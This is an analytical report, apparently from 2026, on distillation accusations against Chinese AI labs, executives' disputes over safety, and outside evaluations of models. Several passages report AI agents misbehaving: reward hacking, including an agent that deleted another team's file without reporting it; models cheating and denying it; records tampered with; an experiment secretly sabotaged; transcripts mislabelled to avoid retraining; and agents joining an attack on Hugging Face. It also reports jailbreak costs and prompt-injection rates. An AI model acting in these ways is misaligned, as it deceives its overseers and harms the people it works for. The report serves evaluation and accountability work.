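Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns "with high confidence". It compared network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their services. Anthropic says information attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

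This is the kind of evidence a company would have if the accusation were true, but readers have only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake", but the post contains one approximate example of a prompt and no account records. In its September publication, Anthropic lists domains and network addresses for several other operations, such as a network of fake dating apps, so that outsiders can look for them. It lists none for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic may have a good reason to leave these details out, since they could help copiers avoid detection, but the omission makes the most politically important accusations the hardest to check.

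The exact counts for each company are less certain than the general finding, because they depend on how Anthropic sorted traffic from proxy services, which it hasn't explained. A proxy service can serve several developers and many ordinary customers at once. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. It later found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts that Alibaba used.

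Some of the evidence also has more than one explanation. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax was chasing the latest capabilities. But customers of a resale service would also want the newest model, and Anthropic said in September that MiniMax secretly owned such a service. MiniMax could have saved those customers' conversations for training, as Anthropic believes it did, but then customers, not MiniMax's researchers, might have written many of the 13 million exchanges.

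Finding a rival's employees among Claude's users doesn't prove copying, because engineers at AI companies also use Claude for ordinary programming, as OpenAI's did before Anthropic cut off their access. The content of the requests is stronger evidence. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude produce step-by-step reasoning in bulk, as well as censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and Party leaders. A developer training a model for the Chinese market would need thousands of these, but it is hard to see why a programmer would.

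OpenAI's memo supports Anthropic's account of DeepSeek, but the two sources are only partly independent, because the companies have similar interests and Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other developers. Still, a false accusation would have been a considerable risk for Anthropic, because the companies it named could have produced their own records. Making the accusation also meant admitting that it had failed to stop well over 100 million exchanges. It is therefore very likely that several Chinese developers collected model outputs in bulk, even if some of the totals are wrong.

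#### Customers who got Claude when they asked for Kimi

One of the September accusations was easier for outsiders to test. Anthropic said that Moonshot had silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek of doing the same with requests from some customers who used its models through outside programming tools.

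Both companies' main models are open-weight, so a customer could have run one on other computers and compared its answers with those from the company's own service. A consistent difference would have shown that the service was not simply running the published model, but it would not have proved that the service's answers came from Claude.

If Anthropic is right, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service during that time may have been scoring Claude without knowing it. Testers who downloaded the weights would have avoided the problem. Anthropic says the forwarded requests also exposed customers' private data, including live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

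### How much of the rivals' ability copying explains

The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are tiny compared with the data used in a model's initial training. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts that model's training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. Assuming, for illustration, an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, the exchanges would total 300 million tokens, or about 1/50,000 of that amount.

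That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because developers mostly use a teacher model's answers in the later stages of training, which need far less data. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a late stage with about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 would be nearly a fifth of that. DeepSeek also used those examples to train small models from Alibaba and Meta, which became much better at reasoning. This is good public evidence that a few hundred thousand well-chosen answers can greatly improve a small model, but it does not show that they would do as much for a large model already near the frontier.

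The figures for 2026 are large enough that volume alone is no longer a reason to doubt the effect, but they overstate the amount of useful training data. A coding agent sends many requests per task. If it sent 50, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July would represent about 242,000 tasks. Also, some of the exchanges were customers' requests, and a developer might have saved only some of those.

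Anthropic says its own unpublished research found that distillation produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these developers collected. The three US agencies go further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". But a company can collect a lot of data that adds little, so scale is better evidence of how valuable the company expected the data to be than of how much the data helped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

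Training a model once with the copied answers and once without them would settle the matter, but only the accused companies could do this for their own models.

#### Looking for traces of one model in another

Outsiders can look for signs of copying in the finished model. When DeepSeek's V3 came out, it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of copying, because the web is full of conversations with ChatGPT and a model can pick up the name from them. Many people nevertheless took it as proof.

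A more systematic method is to train a classifier to recognise which company's model wrote a text, then give it text from the suspected copy. Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, did this in 2025, and its classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's texts to OpenAI. This suggests that R1 learned from a lot of text written by OpenAI's models. It can't show whether DeepSeek collected that text through an API or found it on public web pages, and a similar style doesn't mean that R1's abilities came from OpenAI's models.

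An accuser could produce stronger evidence by inserting an unusual, harmless pattern into its answers to suspicious accounts and giving a description of the pattern to a third party. If the pattern later appeared in a rival's model far more often than expected by chance, anyone could check the result. But a careful copier might filter the pattern out, so failing to find it would prove little.

### The replies

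DeepSeek has given its fullest answer in its scientific papers. In the version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that the base model's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, from which its model may have learned indirectly. This is a plausible explanation for both the ChatGPT remarks and the Copyleaks result. But the statement is about initial training, where distillation matters least, and it predates Anthropic's accusations.

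Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February accusation. TechInformed found no public reply either, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June. The silence counts against the companies, because an innocent company would have had good reason to deny such a charge, but only slightly, because a Chinese company may gain little from arguing with an American one about private logs.

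In the *Global Times*, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that distillation was common throughout the industry. He is right about that, but Anthropic had objected to distillation done secretly and without permission. He also has a connection to one of the accused companies, since Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months later.

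### Motives and counter-charges

When Anthropic made its February accusation, the US government was under pressure to decide how strictly to limit exports of AI chips to China. Chinese developers' progress seemed to weaken the case for the limits, because it suggested that good engineering could make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic argued that this progress depended significantly on American models, and that large-scale copying itself requires advanced chips.

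The second part of this argument is weaker than Anthropic makes it sound. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents, so a copier needs few chips to collect its answers, though it does need chips to train on them, especially for reinforcement learning. But if copying reduces the computing power a developer needs to catch up, chip controls achieve less than their supporters hope. The accusation supports stricter checks on API customers at least as strongly as it supports stricter limits on chips.

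The accusers also had commercial reasons. Chinese developers give away models that compete with products OpenAI and Anthropic sell. US authorities estimate that adversarial distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Any such estimate has to assume how many customers would have paid for an American model if the copied one had not existed, which is very hard to know. OpenAI also raised other subjects in its memo to Congress, including China's rapid construction of power plants and ChatGPT's growth of about 10% a month.

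Critics soon pointed out that the accusers had built their own models from other people's work. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors over books it had downloaded. This is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek copied Claude, but it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that learning from someone else's text without permission is theft. Anthropic has a much stronger case when it objects to fake accounts and broken contracts.

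#### Musk's admission about xAI

Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about it on 30 April 2026, when he was testifying in his own lawsuit against the company. TechRound, citing *The New York Times*, quotes him as replying that "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies", and that xAI had "partly" done so. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) also describes this as an admission.

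Musk's testimony is better evidence than any of the accusations against the Chinese companies, because he was under oath and speaking against his own company's interest. But he didn't say which models xAI had copied, how many answers it had used or how it had obtained them. He later told the court that it was standard practice to use other AIs "to validate your AI", which could mean testing a model rather than training it.

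His claim about the rest of the industry deserves less weight, since it made xAI's conduct look normal. But if one well-funded American company with plenty of chips distilled another company's models, distillation can't be simply a Chinese response to export controls. The US agencies' advisory in September listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had copied, so some of what they took from Grok may have originally come from OpenAI.

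### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a copied model gains the original's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards. In February it said such models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, but offered no data. The Frontier Model Forum made a similar claim about coding models on the same day, also without citing evidence.

The filters around Claude are separate programs, so a developer cannot copy them by collecting Claude's answers. Anthropic also trains Claude itself to refuse some requests, and a model trained on Claude's answers may learn to refuse too if those answers include refusals. A developer that collects only solutions to programming problems will get very few refusals, and one that wants a model that doesn't refuse can delete any it collects.

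In September Anthropic went further, citing its own unpublished research. It said that a distilled model can become more capable in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, presumably because better general reasoning helps in every field. If this is true, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to stop a copier from gaining dangerous abilities. Without seeing the study, readers can't tell how large the effect was, which models Anthropic used, or whether it gave the copy any safety training.

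The developer of a copied model can train it to refuse harmful requests, just as American companies do with their own distilled models. Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused few questions about biological weapons therefore doesn't show that copying weakened its safeguards. A developer that puts little effort into safety will produce a model with weak safeguards whether or not it copies. To isolate the effect of copying, researchers would have to train one version of a base model on a rival's answers and another on data from elsewhere, give both the same safety training, and compare how often each refused harmful requests.

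Anthropic also said that Zhipu's employees, after failing to extract Fable's hacking abilities, switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is unusual evidence about a rival because it rests on the judgement of people who were trying to get past both companies' defences. But Anthropic chose to report it, and readers can't check it or ask the unnamed competitor for a response.

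### What governments and the industry did next

The Frontier Model Forum published its paper on adversarial distillation on 23 February, the day of Anthropic's accusation, according to the forum's *Publications* page. In April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said they would use the forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, adds that they planned to detect such attempts together and report them publicly. Sharing should make attribution more accurate, because a developer that spreads its requests over several companies' services is easier to spot when those companies compare records. It will also make later accusations from the three companies less independent of one another.

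The White House made the accusation the same month. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". The companies had been making very similar claims since February.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies watch for unusual patterns of use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. But an honest tester who sends thousands of similar prompts to measure a model's safety looks much like a copier, and might receive altered answers without knowing it.

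Anthropic now summarises more of Claude's reasoning and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Summaries are less useful for training a rival model, but they also give outside researchers less to examine when studying why Claude acted as it did.

These measures do little about conversations that a developer buys from someone else. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded ordinary users' exchanges with Claude. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct collection, because the requests come from real people with real purposes. It also reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

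## Executives' attacks on rivals' safety records

In 2026, the heads of AI companies criticised one another mostly over how people should build and use AI, and seldom over a particular model. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft attacked Anthropic for teaching Claude that it might be conscious. Elon Musk ridiculed OpenAI and Anthropic for warning of extinction while they prepared to sell shares. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI spoke against handing society over to AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic accused rival executives of repeating slogans. None of them published a test to support their criticism or revealed anything about a rival's model that was not already public.

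When Amodei criticised DeepSeek's model in 2025, he was describing an experiment, and Anthropic later gave Congress figures that showed his wording was too strong. The 2026 remarks included no comparable evidence that could be checked.

### Handing decisions to AI

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) described a view she called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. Her unnamed sources described a consensus "among some employees". Supporters compare the idea to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

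Mills contrasted this view with remarks by two rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Few customers or voters want machines to rule them, so both executives would probably have said much the same whatever Anthropic's employees believed, and their remarks are almost no evidence about Anthropic.

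Amodei's earlier statements are better evidence because anyone can look them up. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources among people. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make better ones.

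Amodei replied within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but his view was mixed on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software. In the same post, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that he did not address his previous remarks.

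Most of those remarks fit his distinction because they concern particular tasks. The economy in his essay fits less easily, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he described it only as one possibility. The Axios headline referred to "surrendering human free will", which went further than the article's sources, who had talked about handing over some decisions. Amodei could therefore reject the headline without denying most of the report.

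The remaining dispute is largely about values. Tests can show whether AI makes a given kind of decision better than people do, but not whether people should keep making that decision anyway. The two sides also don't correspond to the two companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles.

Amodei made one testable claim about his rivals. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports him as saying that some executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He did not compare how much each company's agents may do without a person's approval, or how reliably they stop when told to, though either comparison could have supported the claim. He was also speaking as the head of a company that had gone public six days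 earlier and whose shares had just fallen below their price on the day of the offering.

### Claude's possible welfare

Suleyman's criticism was much more specific. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026), an essay published on 16 September, quotes at length from Claude's constitution, which Anthropic uses in training. Anthropic writes in the constitution that it is not sure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally), but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution".

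He first objects that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that Claude might have an inner life. He also objects that Anthropic encourages human-like qualities in Claude, which make it seem to have a self. Finally, he argues that consciousness is very probably biological, because it seems to have evolved to keep bodies alive and stable.

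The first objection is sound. If training would make Claude express uncertainty whether or not it was conscious, its statements are almost no evidence either way. But this doesn't show that Claude isn't conscious, and Anthropic says only that it doesn't know whether Claude is. Suleyman says flatly that AIs are not conscious, while conceding that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

Suleyman's main practical worry is that people will find Claude much harder to control or switch off if Anthropic trains it to think that its welfare might matter (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*). Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about moral status and one without, and comparing how often each resists being shut down or retrained. Suleyman cites no such experiment. He describes the attack on Hugging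 Face and asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. But those were OpenAI's agents, and by his own account they were only trying to raise a score, so if anything the incident shows that agents can escape control without believing they have rights.

The tests Lynch and colleagues published in July give him mixed support. Claude models often mislabelled transcripts when honest labels would have trained future models not to refuse, which is close to the behaviour he fears. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, not Claude, repeatedly and secretly sabotaged an experiment out of concern for another model's consent. Neither result isolates the effect of telling a model that its welfare might matter.

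In October Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The rule applies only in extreme cases, not to users who swear at Claude in frustration. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that Suleyman later called efforts to protect models' welfare "very dangerous". When asked whether Microsoft would adopt a similar approach, he replied, "No. Not while I'm around".

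Anthropic had published everything that Suleyman criticised, including its "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, and the blog it then set up for the model's writing. Readers can therefore easily check his essay against the sources. He also posted a marked-up copy of the constitution, so they can judge whether he quotes it fairly. He credited Anthropic with "seriousness and good faith", which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to damage a competitor.

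### Warning of extinction while selling shares

Musk accused OpenAI and Anthropic of inconsistency on 15 September at the All-In Summit, where he also promoted his plan for rivals to test one another's models. According to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said it was absurd for them to put the chance of destroying humanity at 10% and then ask investors how many shares they wanted. He also said people should believe the companies when they call their models extremely dangerous, so he was not accusing them of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products.

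The facts only partly support Musk. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within a fortnight. But by the time Musk spoke, Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety as one reason. The 10% figure resembles a personal estimate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had recently given, and was not an official figure from either company.

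TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) describes a draft prospectus, the document that sets out a share offering for buyers, with 80 pages on risks, including this one. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong, as Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But it does show that the company was not warning the public while reassuring its investors.

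Whether it is wrong to sell shares in a technology that might kill everyone is a question of values. The answer depends partly on whether one accepts Anthropic's argument that less careful companies would otherwise develop it first. Musk is badly placed to make this criticism because it also applies to him, though that doesn't answer it. Fortune (2024) reported that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI while putting the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. SpaceX, which had since acquired xAI, sold shares to the public three months before his speech.

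### Critics with money in their targets

Musk also earns money from Anthropic. In November he mocked the company for fearing a superintelligence that it might itself create. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports both this remark and Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Anthropic may well use some of that computing power if it does build a superintelligence.

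*Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports Musk's concession in July that Anthropic was ahead and that he had been "clearly wrong" about it. He added that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Although Musk competes with Anthropic, he also had a financial reason to praise it. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent an entire data centre from him, and a supplier benefits when investors think its largest customers are doing well. His concession was about ability and did not support Anthropic's claims about safety.

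Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic stake makes his criticism of that company somewhat more credible than it would be from a competitor with no shares in it. But Microsoft also has a stake in OpenAI and AI products of its own, which make his criticism less credible, and it is hard to tell which interest is stronger.

Other prominent critics and optimists also have financial stakes. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called xAI a "complete train wreck" in June and thought there was room for both OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*). He has invested in both companies. At the All-In Summit, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described safety as primarily an engineering problem and saw no need to slow the whole industry. Nvidia sells chips to that industry and was considering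 investing in Anthropic's share offering at the time.

### Support between rivals

Rival executives sometimes support each other. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow the growth of their models' abilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, then clarified that he agreed about the danger but did not accept the whole plan.

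A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown until somebody has to slow down, and it loses less by slowing if its competitors do the same. Amodei's essay also contained a promise that outsiders can check. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic committed, whatever its rivals did, to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, with the right to publish what they find.

Suleyman sided with Amodei in the November dispute, agreeing that rivals were relying on slogans. This came ten weeks after his essay against Anthropic's training methods and shortly before he called the company's welfare policy dangerous. Since he also defended Amodei, he is probably judging each question separately, which is some reason to take his criticism of Anthropic seriously.

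### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The harshest public attack on Anthropic's safety record in 2026 came from a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, rather than a competitor. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The list passed 1,000 names within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

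The centre made three main charges, as Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out:

- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, but presents the same ability to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on managing dangerous abilities, by dropping unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

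Readers can check the first two against Anthropic's own documents, and the third against its lobbying and the texts of the bills, so the statement is easier to verify than most of what the executives said. The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on a standard that the signatories don't define. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. Their criticism is of its conduct and marketing, and they give no test results and don't claim that Claude is more dangerous than GPT or Gemini.

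None of the roughly 90 people listed at the launch reported a current job at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Three reported past ties: Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another company; Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher; and Rob Pike, a programmer who used to work at Google. Some employees of competitors may be among the hundreds who signed later.

TIME reported in 2023 that xAI had named the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, its safety adviser, and he still held that role when he defended xAI's testing of Grok 4 in July 2025. The statement lists him only as the centre's director. Readers should have known about his connection to xAI, whether or not he still advised the company in November 2026, although it does not affect charges that they can check for themselves.

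Competitors' staff had good reasons not to sign. Their own employers are also trying to build self-improving AI, and an employee who attacked a rival just before its share offering would have seemed to be promoting their own company. Many AI workers are cautious even when they name no company. Of the 1,134 people who had signed the joint appeal to pace AI development by 28 July, 267 did so anonymously, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

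Former employees have more freedom to criticise. Before SpaceX's offering, a group co-founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley co-wrote a letter to investors about the "unpriced risks" of xAI's safety record, according to an article on Encode AI's website. Critics of both SpaceX and Anthropic timed their warnings for when the company most needed investors' trust. The warnings did not at first deter buyers of Anthropic's shares, which sold for $83 and closed their first day at $97.17.

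## How the rivals' findings compare with those of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have mostly supported what rivals say about how models behave. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan found far more cheating by xAI's Grok 4.7 than by the newest Claude and GPT models, and in 2025 the US government found DeepSeek's models much easier to jailbreak than American ones. But when hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack, not a rival developer. It did so before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

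### Gray Swan's tests of cheating

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that covers 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a loophole instead of doing it properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

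| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

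The difference between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as Opus 5.5.

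Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A rival's criticism of one model can therefore be out of date once its successor is released.

The order changes when Gray Swan tests resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Two Gemini 4 models resisted it best, with break rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, and Claude models were close behind, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with at least one of 15 different attacks succeeding 94.3% of the time. That would correspond to a success rate of about 17% per attack if the attacks succeeded independently.

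#### Cheating in other tests

Other outside tests make the low scores of OpenAI and Anthropic look less reassuring. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks with clear rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's cheating rate at 14.1%.

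That model is older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's table, and the tasks were different. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks, and agents seem to cheat much more when a task is very hard or impossible. Telling agents not to cheat may not help. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a test in which the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

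The ranking may be more dependable than the rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check. A Claude model had the lowest rate of taking them, at 0%. This broadly agrees with Gray Swan's finding that recent Claude models seldom cheat, though Thaman's tests were published in May and cover earlier models.

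### Whether the ranking agrees with the rivals' claims

Developers have published few tests of one another's newest models. The nearest comparison is the July 2026 study of the previous generation by Lynch and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic. Claude does well and Grok does badly in both sets of results. The results differ for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 tampered with financial records in 13 of 20 runs, and for Google's small models, where Gemini 3.5 Flash never did so.

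Newer model versions may explain some of the difference. The tests also measure different faults. In the fraud scenario, a dishonest founder wanted the model to hide a payment, so a very obedient model would do badly. In Gray Swan's test, the fault is cheating the person the model works for, so obedience should help. OpenAI's models could therefore do badly on the first test and well on the second without either test being wrong.

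The results for Grok also fit what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about xAI in July 2025, though they were discussing a much older model. The research organisation FAR.AI provides closer support. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

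Outside testing gives little support to Dario Amodei's complaint in November that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. He may have had OpenAI in mind, but its models cheated less than his own company's in Gray Swan's test. That result is relevant to human control because some of the cheating consisted of crossing boundaries that an agent should respect. However, the test doesn't measure how readily an agent stops when a person tells it to, which is closer to what Amodei was talking about.

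### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these main results:

- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
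- Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the first two results are not the product of choosing a weak example.

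These findings support American developers' general claim that DeepSeek's safeguards were poor, and they show a wider gap than Anthropic found. R1-0528 answered Anthropic's questions about biological weapons less than twice as often as the two Claude models did, whereas in CAISI's test it complied nearly 12 times as often as the American models. The two tests used different requests, and CAISI used a jailbreak, but a competitor that wanted to exaggerate would hardly have published the more moderate comparison. NIST gives no separate figure for biological weapons, so the evaluation doesn't test Amodei's statement that DeepSeek did worse than almost any other model on that subject. It also can't show whether DeepSeek copied American models.

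The government had its own interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of comparisons sometimes favoured his conclusion. For example, NIST's statement that DeepSeek costs more is based on a comparison with one American model, which was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

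CAISI has also published findings that reflect badly on American companies. NIST reports that, in a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI caught GPT-5 looking up a solution online three times and o3 once. It identified no such case for DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 or for Alibaba's QwQ. Four cases are too few to rank the companies, but CAISI's decision to publish them is some evidence that it isn't only trying to promote American AI.

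Gray Swan's results for newer models suggest that Lutnick was wrong to divide models by nationality. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did badly on prompt injection, with a break rate of 64.7%, but Nvidia's Nemotron, an American model, did worse. Both are open-weight models. In the cheating test, the open-weight models, from Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai among others, all did better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone choosing a model would learn more from such scores than from the developer's nationality.

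### Grades for the companies themselves

Tests of a model reveal little about whether its developer protects whistleblowers or has a plan for a dangerous result. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, tries to assess these practices by grading companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) explains how the institute selects indicators, collects evidence and has an independent panel review the companies.

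In the July 2025 edition of its index, the institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, xAI and Meta a D, and DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Zhipu an F. Barak and Marks criticised xAI that same month, and its low grade supports their criticism. The middling grades for their own employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggest that they were too generous to the rest of the industry. The institute also credited OpenAI with being the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which tests of GPT-4.1 or o3 could not have shown.

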